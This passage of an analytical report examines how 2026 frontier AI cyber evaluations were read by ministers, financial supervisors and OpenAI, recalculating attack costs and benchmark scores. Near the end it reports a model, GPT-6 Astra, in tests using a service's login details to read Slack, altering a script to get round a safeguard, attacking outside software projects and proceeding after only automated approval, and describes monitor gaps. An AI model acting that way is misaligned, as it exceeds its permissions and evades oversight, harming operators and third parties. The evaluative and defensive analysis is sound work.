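The advice varied much less than the descriptions. Kendall and Jarvis said that the steps against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against traditional ones. New Zealand's NCSC likewise told organisations in *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* that effective security controls were still the best defence. The main addition was ASD's recommendation to use AI for defence. ASD cited flaws that Mozilla had found in its Firefox browser using Mythos Preview, so this recommendation did not depend on AISI's test.

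Black used the mildest adverb but made the firmest demand, reminding operators of their security duties and saying that Ofcom would contact them to review progress. The ministers could only urge businesses to act. Black could demand more because Ofcom is a regulator, and operators would have had the same duties if Black had written "substantially".

Public spending does not seem to have depended on the wording either. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, given on 22 April, Jarvis (2026) announced £90 million for cyber resilience and a pledge under which large organisations would make security a board responsibility and require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers. He mentioned Mythos Preview, but he also said that the NCSC had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, more than double the total for the year before. Those incidents would have been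 a reason to spend the money even if AISI had never tested the model.

The wording could still lead organisations that broadly follow the official advice to act in the wrong order. A water company that read ASD's update might decide that the barrier around its pumps was good enough and postpone testing it, even though ASD also recommends restricting movement inside networks. A well-defended bank that read the ministers' letter might pay for emergency work before checking whether its monitoring would detect an attack at machine speed.

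### The case for and against short, strong warnings

Ministers have good reasons to be brief and forceful. Officials have recommended the same basic measures for years, but businesses still apply them unevenly, according to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*. Jarvis argued that no government can make security decisions for every organisation, so it has to persuade them. The firms most like AISI's undefended network are also among the least likely to read a technical evaluation.

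For those firms, acting on an exaggerated warning costs little. A hypothetical small firm might spend £2,000 a year on basic protection against a breach that would cost it £200,000. The spending pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by more than one percentage point. That decision hardly depends on whether task lengths grow eight-fold or 5.9-fold in a year.

The Record reports, however, that the security technologist Bruce Schneier cautioned against overstating the immediate threat, since similar warnings had accompanied earlier AI tools. A board that hears several warnings and sees no attack may ignore the next one. Exaggerated warnings also poorly serve a large company that already has basic security measures in place and needs to know what the test left out.

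A short warning also tends to get shorter and less accurate as others pass it on. In June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". That sentence is about how often to review a risk assessment. Computer Weekly applied the timescale to the attacks themselves in its headline, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). CBS News applied it to AI getting past security systems, in *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*, reported that models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away.

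The ministers could have included the limits of the test and still kept their letter short. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor quoted in The Record, conveyed them in one sentence by comparing the model to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper. The letter could have said: "Mythos is the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network in our tests, which started inside the network and had no defenders. The length of security task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every five months." This is 45 words long, and the two sentences it would replace are 56. The ministers' three requests to businesses could have followed unchanged.

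## Financial authorities: a price per attack and changes in supervision

In the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large Wall Street banks to discuss it, according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. In May, supervisors in London and New York issued statements to firms, and US federal supervisors reportedly changed their examination plans. In July, four staff members of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, put a price on an attack run by AI. The price came too late to influence the May decisions, but it is the easiest of these claims to check because it comes from AISI's test settings.

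### From a token budget to a price

Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Mythos moment?* that a full attack chain "consumes approximately 100 million tokens". They estimated that this would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview at cloud prices, about a fifth as much on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and as little as $50 to $100 on cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek. They concluded that the cost of an attack is not prohibitive and that less sophisticated attackers will find it easier to mount one as prices fall. The paper's views are not necessarily those of the BIS.

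The 100 million tokens are the limit that AISI set for each attempt at The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network attack. The note under the paper's chart correctly describes the figure as a budget per attempt, but the text treats it as the amount that a complete attack uses. Mythos Preview completed the simulation in only three of its ten attempts, so most attempts at that price did not produce a complete attack.

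If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the average cost per success is C/p. At the BIS prices of $5,000 to $10,000 per attempt and a success rate of 30%, that is about $17,000 to $33,000. Five independent attempts would cost $25,000 to $50,000 and give the attacker an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one success. Successful attempts can end before the tokens run out, which lowers the cost a little. For example, if all three successes had ended after 30 million tokens, the lower figure of $17,000 would fall only to about $13,000.

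Ten attempts also leave the success rate uncertain. If the true rate is between 11% and 60%, the cost of a success could be anywhere from $8,000 to about $90,000. AISI had published newer counts for both models by the time the BIS paper came out, but the paper uses the April results. The table applies the paper's prices to both sets of counts.

| Model | BIS price per attempt | Completions in ten attempts | Cost per success |
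|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, reported in April | $5,000–10,000 | 3 | $17,000–33,000 |
| Mythos Preview, reported in May | $5,000–10,000 | 6 | $8,000–17,000 |
| GPT-5.5, reported in April | $1,000–2,000 | 2 | $5,000–10,000 |
| GPT-5.5, reported in May | $1,000–2,000 | 3 | $3,000–7,000 |

On these figures, GPT-5.5 was the cheaper way to get a completed attack, even though it succeeded less often.

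*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post that the BIS paper cites, had already warned against this kind of mistake. It described how the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total, and the researchers could not have known beforehand which one would succeed. They wrote that the smaller number "only makes sense with full hindsight". The other runs turned up several dozen more findings, whereas a failed attempt to take over a network may leave the attacker with nothing.

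### The models at $50 to $100

The second faulty step concerns the cheap models, Grok and DeepSeek. A price per attack means little for a model that has never completed the attack, and neither model appears in the chart of range results in *A Mythos moment?*. On 17 July, three days before the paper came out, AISI reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro had made ten attempts at The Last Ones with the same limit of 100 million tokens. On average, it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was behind the best models of its time. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, stalled around step 11. AISI gave no result for Grok.

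AISI did not state how many times DeepSeek's model solved the range, but the number must be zero. UK AISI / CAISI reported on 23 July that all the publicly released models that had solved it before Kimi K3 were closed, and DeepSeek's model is open.

A model that fails ten times in a row may still be able to succeed. If its true success rate is p, the probability of ten straight failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. (The Wilson interval used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 28% because it is two-sided and uses a different formula.) If DeepSeek's true rate were as high as 26%, a success would cost $190 to $390 at the BIS prices. If the rate were zero, DeepSeek would never succeed, however much was spent. Its poor average progress suggests a rate much closer to zero than to 26%.

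The paper was nearly right about where things were heading. A result published three days later showed that Kimi K3, whose developer planned to let anyone download it, had completed the range once in ten attempts. If each run cost $46, as AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, one success would cost about $460.

### An error in the other direction

The BIS price for a single attempt also looks too high. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while the BIS method gives $1,000 to $2,000 for Opus 4.8. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI estimated $1.19, while the BIS method gives $50 to $100. AISI used the developers' advertised prices and may have paid different prices for the open models, but that could hardly explain gaps this large.

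A likely cause is that a model working through a long attack rereads its own record at every step. These repeated tokens make up much of the total, and developers usually charge far less for text that the model has just read. Aldasoro and colleagues mention only the balance between input tokens and the more expensive output tokens. Their figures imply an average of $50 to $100 per million tokens for Mythos Preview, while AISI's $85 run works out at 85 cents per million for Opus.

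If Mythos Preview costs about five times as much as Opus, as the BIS paper suggests, a run would cost around $425 at AISI's rates. With three successes in ten, a completed attack would cost about $1,400, well below the BIS figure for a single attempt. The BIS estimate leaves out failed attempts, which makes it too low, but its token price is probably too high, and the second error may be larger.

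The difference affects whether the AI is cheaper than a human attacker. An expert's 20 hours on the range would cost $4,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. Mythos Preview would have cost more than that at the BIS prices, but less at $1,400. These figures exclude the cost of breaking into the network, since AISI's attacker starts inside it, and the cost of getting past a security team.

A bank does not need to know whether an attack costs $1,400 or $33,000. A criminal group that expects a ransom of $1 million would pay either amount just as readily, so the paper's general conclusion that cost will not stop attacks on large institutions still holds. The exact price matters more to a small payments firm, because a very low price would make it worthwhile to attack thousands of small targets. The $50 figure was the most relevant to such a firm, but it had the weakest support.

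### What the rest of the BIS paper rests on

The paper's broader claim is that costs "may favour attackers", because a defender must protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in. This is a reasonable argument about getting into a network. It is weaker once the attacker is inside, because the attacker may then have to complete many steps unnoticed and the defender needs to catch only one. Carlini and colleagues expect that attackers might gain in the short term and defenders in the long term, as software companies use the same models to fix flaws before release. There is already some evidence of this. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes to Firefox rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

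The authorities' main recommendations would hold whether an attack cost $50 or $50,000. When many banks run the same software, a bank that finds a flaw in it protects all the others but bears the full cost of the search, so each bank will look for fewer flaws than would be best for the system. Supervisors therefore have good reason to organise joint scanning and information-sharing.

Later publications nevertheless repeated the price and the claim about costs without their conditions. The headline of ABA Banking Journal's *BIS* (2026) stated as fact that bad actors have a "financial edge", though the article itself said "may". In September, *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) repeated both prices in a footnote as the cost of "mounting a full attack chain". The paper was written for supervisors, and its reference list includes the AISI post that shows DeepSeek falling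 short.

### The joint statement in London

On 15 May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury told regulated firms that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". They added that the models were faster and cheaper and worked at greater scale. *FCA, Bank of England and Treasury joint statement on frontier AI models*, a reprint by the payments consultancy Neopay, shows that the text names no model or test but links the words "cyber capabilities" to an outside page.

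AISI's results support part of this claim. Two days earlier, AISI had reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview got a perfect score on AISI's longest single tasks. On the range, even this version failed in four of ten attempts. AISI labels a task "practitioner" if it calls for three to ten years of experience, so a model that solves one has matched people with that experience on that task, but has not been shown to exceed them. To show that models exceed practitioners, evaluators would have to give both the same targets and compare how often each succeeds.

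Anthropic had made a narrower claim in April, that models could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws (quoted in Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The three authorities extended the comparison to cyber capabilities in general, which would include getting into a defended network and staying hidden. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), changed "are already exceeding" to "may already exceed" and limited the comparison to speed, scale and cost. This wording is closer to the evidence than the original, but a board that read only the summary would not have known how strongly its supervisors had worded the claim.

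The authorities asked boards to understand the risks and consider them when deciding what to spend, particularly on systems that suppliers no longer support. They wanted firms to fix more flaws, faster, manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software, consider automated defences and insurance, and be able to recover quickly. They said they did not intend to introduce new expectations, but Baker McKenzie reads this as a clear signal of how the FCA will apply existing rules.

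If the claim about practitioners was too strong, most of the money spent in response would still be useful, because tested backups and good access controls also protect against human attackers. Faster patching is the exception, because a hurried update can take down a payment system, a risk the authorities told firms to manage. Let q be the chance that an attacker exploits a flaw while the firm tests the update, L the loss from a breach, r the extra chance of an outage from skipping the tests, and D the cost of that outage. The firm should install the update at once if q × L is larger than r × D.

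Suppose installing a patch without testing it adds a 1% chance of an outage costing £1 million, an expected loss of £10,000. If a breach would cost £20 million and the chance of one during testing is 0.1%, waiting has an expected cost of £20,000, and the bank should install the patch immediately. If the chance is only 0.02%, the expected cost of waiting falls to £4,000, and the bank should test first. Exaggerating attackers' abilities could therefore lead a bank to take down its own systems with an untested patch. If those abilities were understated, a bank that kept to its monthly patching cycle would leave known flaws open to attackers who need only hours to exploit them.

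### New York's two letters

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, insurers and virtual-currency firms licensed in the state, sent two letters on 21 May. One was an advisory to security chiefs about frontier AI. The other was general guidance for periods of heightened cyber threat, whether from new technology or events such as a war. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* describes how the advisory refers readers to particular parts of the guidance.

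NYDFS cited little evidence in its letters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* quotes its statement that certain models "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding flaws and exploits. Another law firm inferred in Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026) that Mythos Preview had probably prompted the letters. The department also understated the threat by describing these abilities as not yet broadly available. GPT-5.5 had already been on sale for four weeks, and AISI had found no clear difference between it and Mythos Preview on the range.

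It overstated the threat in its definition of a heightened environment, which Insurance Journal (2026) quotes as a period when risks are "significantly elevated and therefore have a high likelihood" of affecting a firm's systems or data. A significant increase in risk does not necessarily make a breach likely. If a firm's yearly chance of a serious breach rises from 1% to 3%, it will still probably get through the year without one. A firm that took the definition literally might prepare for an imminent attack when it should be planning for several years of higher risk. Data Protection Report similarly argues that each new model will raise the threat level again and the heightened environment will become normal. If so, emergency shifts and frozen projects are harder to justify than permanent improvements.

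The department asked firms to update their risk assessments and fix flaws faster. It also asked them to divide their networks, test their backups, adopt login methods that resist phishing, and have people check AI-written code before use. The letters create no new legal duties, but Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners and enforcement staff to ask how firms weighed each recommendation, some of which go beyond the minimum in the state's rules.

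If the threat proves smaller than the department thought, the main cost will fall on small firms such as insurance brokers, which may pay for reviews and records mainly to satisfy an examiner. A broker can limit this cost by recording which recommendations it rejected and why. Firms that took "not yet broadly available" to mean they could wait will have lost months of preparation if the threat proves larger.

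### The pause in examinations

In a more unusual step, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were reportedly pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks as of 20 May 2026 (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*). The report cites anonymous sources and gives neither the number of examinations nor the length of the pause. The OCC declined to comment, and the Federal Reserve had no immediate comment.

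This decision was based on a better kind of evidence than AISI's ranges could provide. Several of the banks had access to Mythos Preview and were running it on their own systems, and their initial panic had given way to "a long to-do list". Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, thought hundreds of people at his bank were working on it full time. The sources said the pause was meant to give banks time for this work and let supervisors test the technology themselves. They added that examiners were still in contact with the banks and that a delay did not mean less oversight.

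Pausing examinations still reduces oversight. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) to Congress describes supervision as finding material and emerging concerns and requiring banks to correct them where necessary. Postponing an examination delays any correction that would have followed. The expected cost of the pause is f × h × m × L, where f is the chance that the examination would find a serious weakness unknown to the bank, h is the monthly chance that somebody exploits it, m is the delay in months and L is the loss. With invented values of f = 20%, h = 0.5%, m = 3 and L = $100 million, the expected cost is $300,000 per bank.

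The pause is worthwhile if the staff it frees prevent a larger expected loss than that. Evidence that attackers have become more dangerous does not show whether the pause is worthwhile, because it raises h as well as the value of the staff's work. The supervisors needed to know that skilled staff were the bottleneck and that the flaws on the banks' lists were worse than those an examiner would probably find. An examiner may look for weak logins, poor backups or an unprepared board, which a model scanning source code might miss.

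If Mythos Preview had turned out to be less capable than feared, the banks would have finished their lists early and the supervisors could have ended the pause, so that mistake would have done limited harm. A pause that left a bank with a basic weakness just as attackers improved would have done more. Germany's supervisor, Bafin, found a way to reduce the harm from both mistakes. It set up a division for short, targeted "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than full reviews, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

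The US agencies also changed examinations in July. OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) announced tighter procedures, such as reading the most sensitive documents at the bank instead of copying them to government systems. The statement covers sensitive information in general, but the procedures would be especially useful for lists of unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to any attacker who stole them from a supervisor.

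### Those who thought the alarm excessive

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". But Alex Stamos, a security expert at the start-up Corridor, called Anthropic's presentation a "marketing schtick", American Banker reported, and the investor Ramez Naam saw a "relatively normal" release that followed the existing trend. Ted Pick, the head of Morgan Stanley, told analysts that "AI is our friend", as quoted in American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. Dimon said in the same week that AI had made cyber risk worse. Despite this difference, Noonan and colleagues list both Morgan Stanley and Dimon's bank, JPMorgan Chase, among those that had formed special teams to work with the model.

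The most specific objection came from Aisle, a security firm. It gave the flaws that Anthropic had publicised to small, cheap open-weight models, which "recovered much of the same analysis". This counts against the idea that Mythos Preview was unique, but it does not show that the small models could have found the flaws unaided. Aisle already knew where to look, whereas Anthropic had needed a thousand runs to find the flaw in OpenBSD. If models that anyone can download have much of the same ability, restricting access to Mythos Preview protects banks less than Anthropic hoped.

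Sceptics also argue that AI mainly speeds up existing methods, while most breaches still start with weak logins or unpatched known flaws, Crisanto and colleagues report. Supervisors largely accept this. In the countries Crisanto and colleagues reviewed, financial authorities added almost no AI-specific rules and told firms to apply established controls faster. Kutler and Weldon report that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that the model could help banks find their own weaknesses as well as help attackers, and that the Fed would consider its approach as it learned more. Bailey answered that banks are so closely connected that one country cannot contain the damage alone. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, was more alarmed and raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated"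 in March to "severe" in June, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026).

The supervisors' answer works well for basic controls, which a bank needs whether Stamos or Bailey is right, but less well for speed. A British group of authorities and financial firms expects the time allowed for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours. Yet in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws identified by CISA, the US cyber agency, down from 38% a year earlier, according to figures from Verizon that Crisanto and colleagues cite. A shorter deadline will not make firms that already cannot keep up work faster. Supervisors would do better to ask which flaws a firm will fix first, who can approve taking a system offline to do it, and what other work will have to wait.

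## A laboratory's own rating: GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A laboratory's rating of its own model looks easier to use than the scores that the financial supervisors had to interpret from other people's tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The rating governs how OpenAI itself must handle the model, though a customer could easily mistake it for a warning about the danger of using Astra.

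### What the rating means and requires

The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A model rated High significantly increases a risk that already exists, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. A model rated Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, either of two abilities is enough for a Critical rating:

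- It can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human help.
- It can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish when it has only a general goal.

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so defenders have no update to install. A hardened system has extra protections against attack.

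If OpenAI rates a model High, it must have strong enough safeguards in place before releasing it. If it rates a model Critical, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release. It must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Scores inform the rating, but the group also uses "holistic judgment".

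OpenAI therefore decides both whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The 2025 Framework left the Critical standard to be specified later, so outsiders cannot use it to check the safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the Framework before any model reached Critical, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the revision as future work.

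By then, the possibility of a Critical rating had already changed how OpenAI worked. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out the rating. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false.

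OpenAI also suspended some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It did so partly because of the rating and partly because it was tightening security after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test in July. Still, the delays were expensive, which makes it hard to dismiss the rating as marketing.

### The evidence for the rating

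The strongest evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal and left it to work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received the target's source code, ordinary research tools and web access, and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its findings, but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

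One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The other target was the kernel, or core, of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account, so an attacker would first need access to such an account.

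These results show that Astra can do what the first definition describes, but the definition requires "many" critical systems and there were only two successes. Irregular also tested the model and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The second definition concerns whole attacks, so AISI's later test on its Zero Energy range is more relevant to it. A strict reader could therefore say that OpenAI had not fully demonstrated either ability when it announced the rating.

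The rating was still reasonable. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. If it wrongly rated Astra Critical, it would lose time and money on safeguards, but if it wrongly rated Astra High, it might develop a very dangerous model without enough protection. A laboratory should accept weaker evidence for the higher rating when rating a model too low would do much more harm than rating it too high.

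### Two questions for a buyer

A customer needs a different kind of evidence because the Framework concerns catastrophes. A ransomware attack that closes one hospital group falls far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but a model rated High could easily help with such an attack if the group has unpatched servers. A rating below Critical should therefore not reassure the customer.

The Framework also uses an old baseline. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger is that people could not cause the same harm with tools that predate frontier AI, such as those available in 2021. A firm needs to know how much Astra adds to what attackers can already do with today's tools, including other capable models.

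Two questions are easy to confuse when a firm considers buying such a model:

1. Is it safe to use this model here?
2. How does its existence change the threat to us?

Whether Astra is safe for a firm to use depends on what the firm lets it read and change, how reliably it stays within its instructions, and who can stop it. The threat from outsiders using Astra to attack the firm depends on who can get it to carry out an attack, how much better they do with it, and how well the firm defends itself. Refusing to buy Astra removes the danger that it will delete the firm's files by mistake, but leaves the firm just as exposed to criminals who use it. Buying it could reduce that exposure if the security team uses it to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them.

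Scores are mostly relevant to the threat from outside, and even for that threat, OpenAI's figures do not describe the version of Astra that most people can use. The system card reports that standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that a flaw can be attacked), compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for approved defenders. To get similar help, an attacker would have to get round the safeguards, obtain an approved account or use another model.

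### Why 100% became 39%

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix, and has to turn the flaw into an attack. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. The model has five attempts at each flaw and gets full marks if any of them achieves this last sign.

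Astra could therefore exploit every flaw on the list at least once in five attempts when given a lot of help at the start. The test does not show that it could break into any browser without that help.

Astra's training data may also have included information about some of these flaws, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled another known flaw and exploited that instead. This would work for a real attacker if the target had not been updated, but it is poor evidence of how well Astra would exploit a flaw that was not in its training data.

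OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The system card describes the test, and the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 39.0%.

Contamination probably does not explain the whole 61-point drop. The new test includes official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions. The scoring also seems to differ. If OpenAI had counted how many of the 20 flaws Astra exploited, the score would be a multiple of 5%. A score of 39.0% suggests an average over repeated attempts, while ExploitBench combines the best results from five attempts. If a model exploits a flaw in 39% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%, so the same ability can produce very different scores under the two methods.

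Comparing the models is more informative. On the new test, Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI gave it more room to finish, so Astra's score was between three and seven times as high. On the old test, Astra led by only 21.5 points because it could not score above 100%, which it reached even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. Researchers call such a test saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag tasks and another benchmark, CVE-Bench, for the same reason. A newer test of reverse engineering is already close to saturation, with Astra solving 99.2% of tasks within four attempts.

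So the buyer should read 100% as a limit of the test and 39% as evidence that Astra can often exploit recent flaws once it knows where they are. Neither result measures how likely an attacker is to get in, but both are a reason for a firm to check how long its browsers stay out of date after a fix comes out.

### Difficulty labels that do not order the results

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite reduces contamination by using current products as targets. Irregular sorts the challenges into tiers by expected difficulty.

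| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's scores rose slightly from Easy to Hard. Irregular's predictions may be wrong, or what makes a target hard for a person may matter less to a model. The difference could also be chance. Irregular does not give the size of each tier, but only seven of the suite's 226 challenges are Elite. Even if the other 219 were split evenly between Medium and Hard, a nine-point gap would be too small to rule out chance.

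A firm therefore cannot conclude that its systems are "Hard", and so safer than "Medium" ones, without knowing which products were in each tier and how Irregular had configured them. The overall result also depends on the mix of challenges. Astra solved 86 of 226, but the same model would have had a higher success rate if the set had included more Easy challenges.

Astra's score of zero on the Elite tier is some evidence that the hardest targets can withstand it, but the tier had only seven challenges. If those were a random sample of similar targets, a model that could solve up to about 35% of such targets might still fail all seven. A bank should therefore not treat the zero as proof that its own systems would withstand Astra.

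### A ranking that a scaffold overturned

Buyers who see scores from different models may also want to know which model is the most dangerous. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that works on defence, tried to answer this by testing 18 models on a live company-style network with intrusion sensors. The firm averaged each model's score for finding flaws with its score for progress through an attack. The models issued commands without a scaffold because the firm wanted to measure their own ability.

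On Booz Allen's index, Claude Mythos came first with 80 points and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. But when Booz Allen gave Sonnet an attack harness, its term for a scaffold built for hacking, Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a gap of 67 points. That is probably too precise, since Booz Allen's findings give no score for Sonnet with the harness. Sonnet had scored zero on finding flaws, which makes up half of the index, and Booz Allen does not specify whether the harness improved that score.

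The result shows that a low rank without a harness does not guarantee that a model is safe. It does not establish a new ranking, because Mythos might move ahead again with its own harness. Booz Allen had not tested Chinese or open-weight models with optimised harnesses either, but it suspects that some of them could complete a full attack with one.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the finding. As The Next Web points out, it published the index alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting attacks by AI. Such a product is easier to sell if customers believe that ordinary models are more dangerous than they look. The general point is still credible, because AISI and Irregular had also been unable to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

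By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models and had a new leader, Claude Opus 5, and four of the top ten were new entries. The index still tested models without a scaffold. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack because Booz Allen did not have specially authorised accounts, so their attack results reflect access as well as ability. A security team that had prepared only for the top models on the September list would have had to start again within two months. It would do better to check which stages of an attack its own controls can stop, whichever model the attacker uses.

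### Whether to switch Astra on

OpenAI turned Astra off by default for Enterprise customers at launch and let their administrators enable it. This gave firms time to decide, but employees with individual Plus or Pro subscriptions would also get access. An administrator who left Astra off still needed a rule about staff using personal accounts for work.

Standard Astra can review code and help fix flaws, which is enough for most firms. A security team that needs working exploits to test its own systems could apply for Daybreak Blue, and each member would have to turn on extra account security. In November OpenAI added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws.

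For everyday use, the Critical rating matters less than whether Astra stays within its task. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. The flagged cases included using a service's login details to read Slack messages and altering a script to get round a safeguard, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A firm running 2,000 similar tasks a week could expect about one case of serious misbehaviour a week.

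AISI gave Astra simulated security challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and made internet access appear to be available. When the instructions did not mention whether Astra could use the internet, it attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI chose unusually hard tasks and Astra often recognised that it might be in a simulation, so the 12% is not an estimate for office work. But the difference between the two conditions suggests that administrators can reduce the risk with little effort by writing down what the model may not touch. They should also enforce these limits with permissions, because Astra sometimes asked for approval and then went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

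OpenAI also monitors Astra for signs that it is exceeding its instructions and can pause or end a conversation. This protection depends on how a firm connects to the model. OpenAI does not apply this monitoring to its Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through its newer Responses interface can trigger an alert, but OpenAI cannot pause them automatically. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor reacts.

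Enterprise customers can have these alerts sent to their own security team, but they have to set this up and allow for false alarms. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused task and let it continue, while a task running through the API stops. An administrator could begin by giving a small group read-only access to the files they need and sending alerts to a named person. Jobs that would do damage if they stopped halfway, such as moving a customer database, should wait until the firm has tested how to recover from an interruption.

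## What models found when run on real systems

Administrators who enable a model such as Astra can also use it to look for flaws in their own code or network. Several organisations did this with frontier models in 2026 and found anywhere from hundreds of flaws to a single minor one.

### Firefox and curl

Mozilla began searching Firefox's code with frontier models in February 2026. Searches with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla then used an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities from that search, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s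 Mythos AI* (2026).

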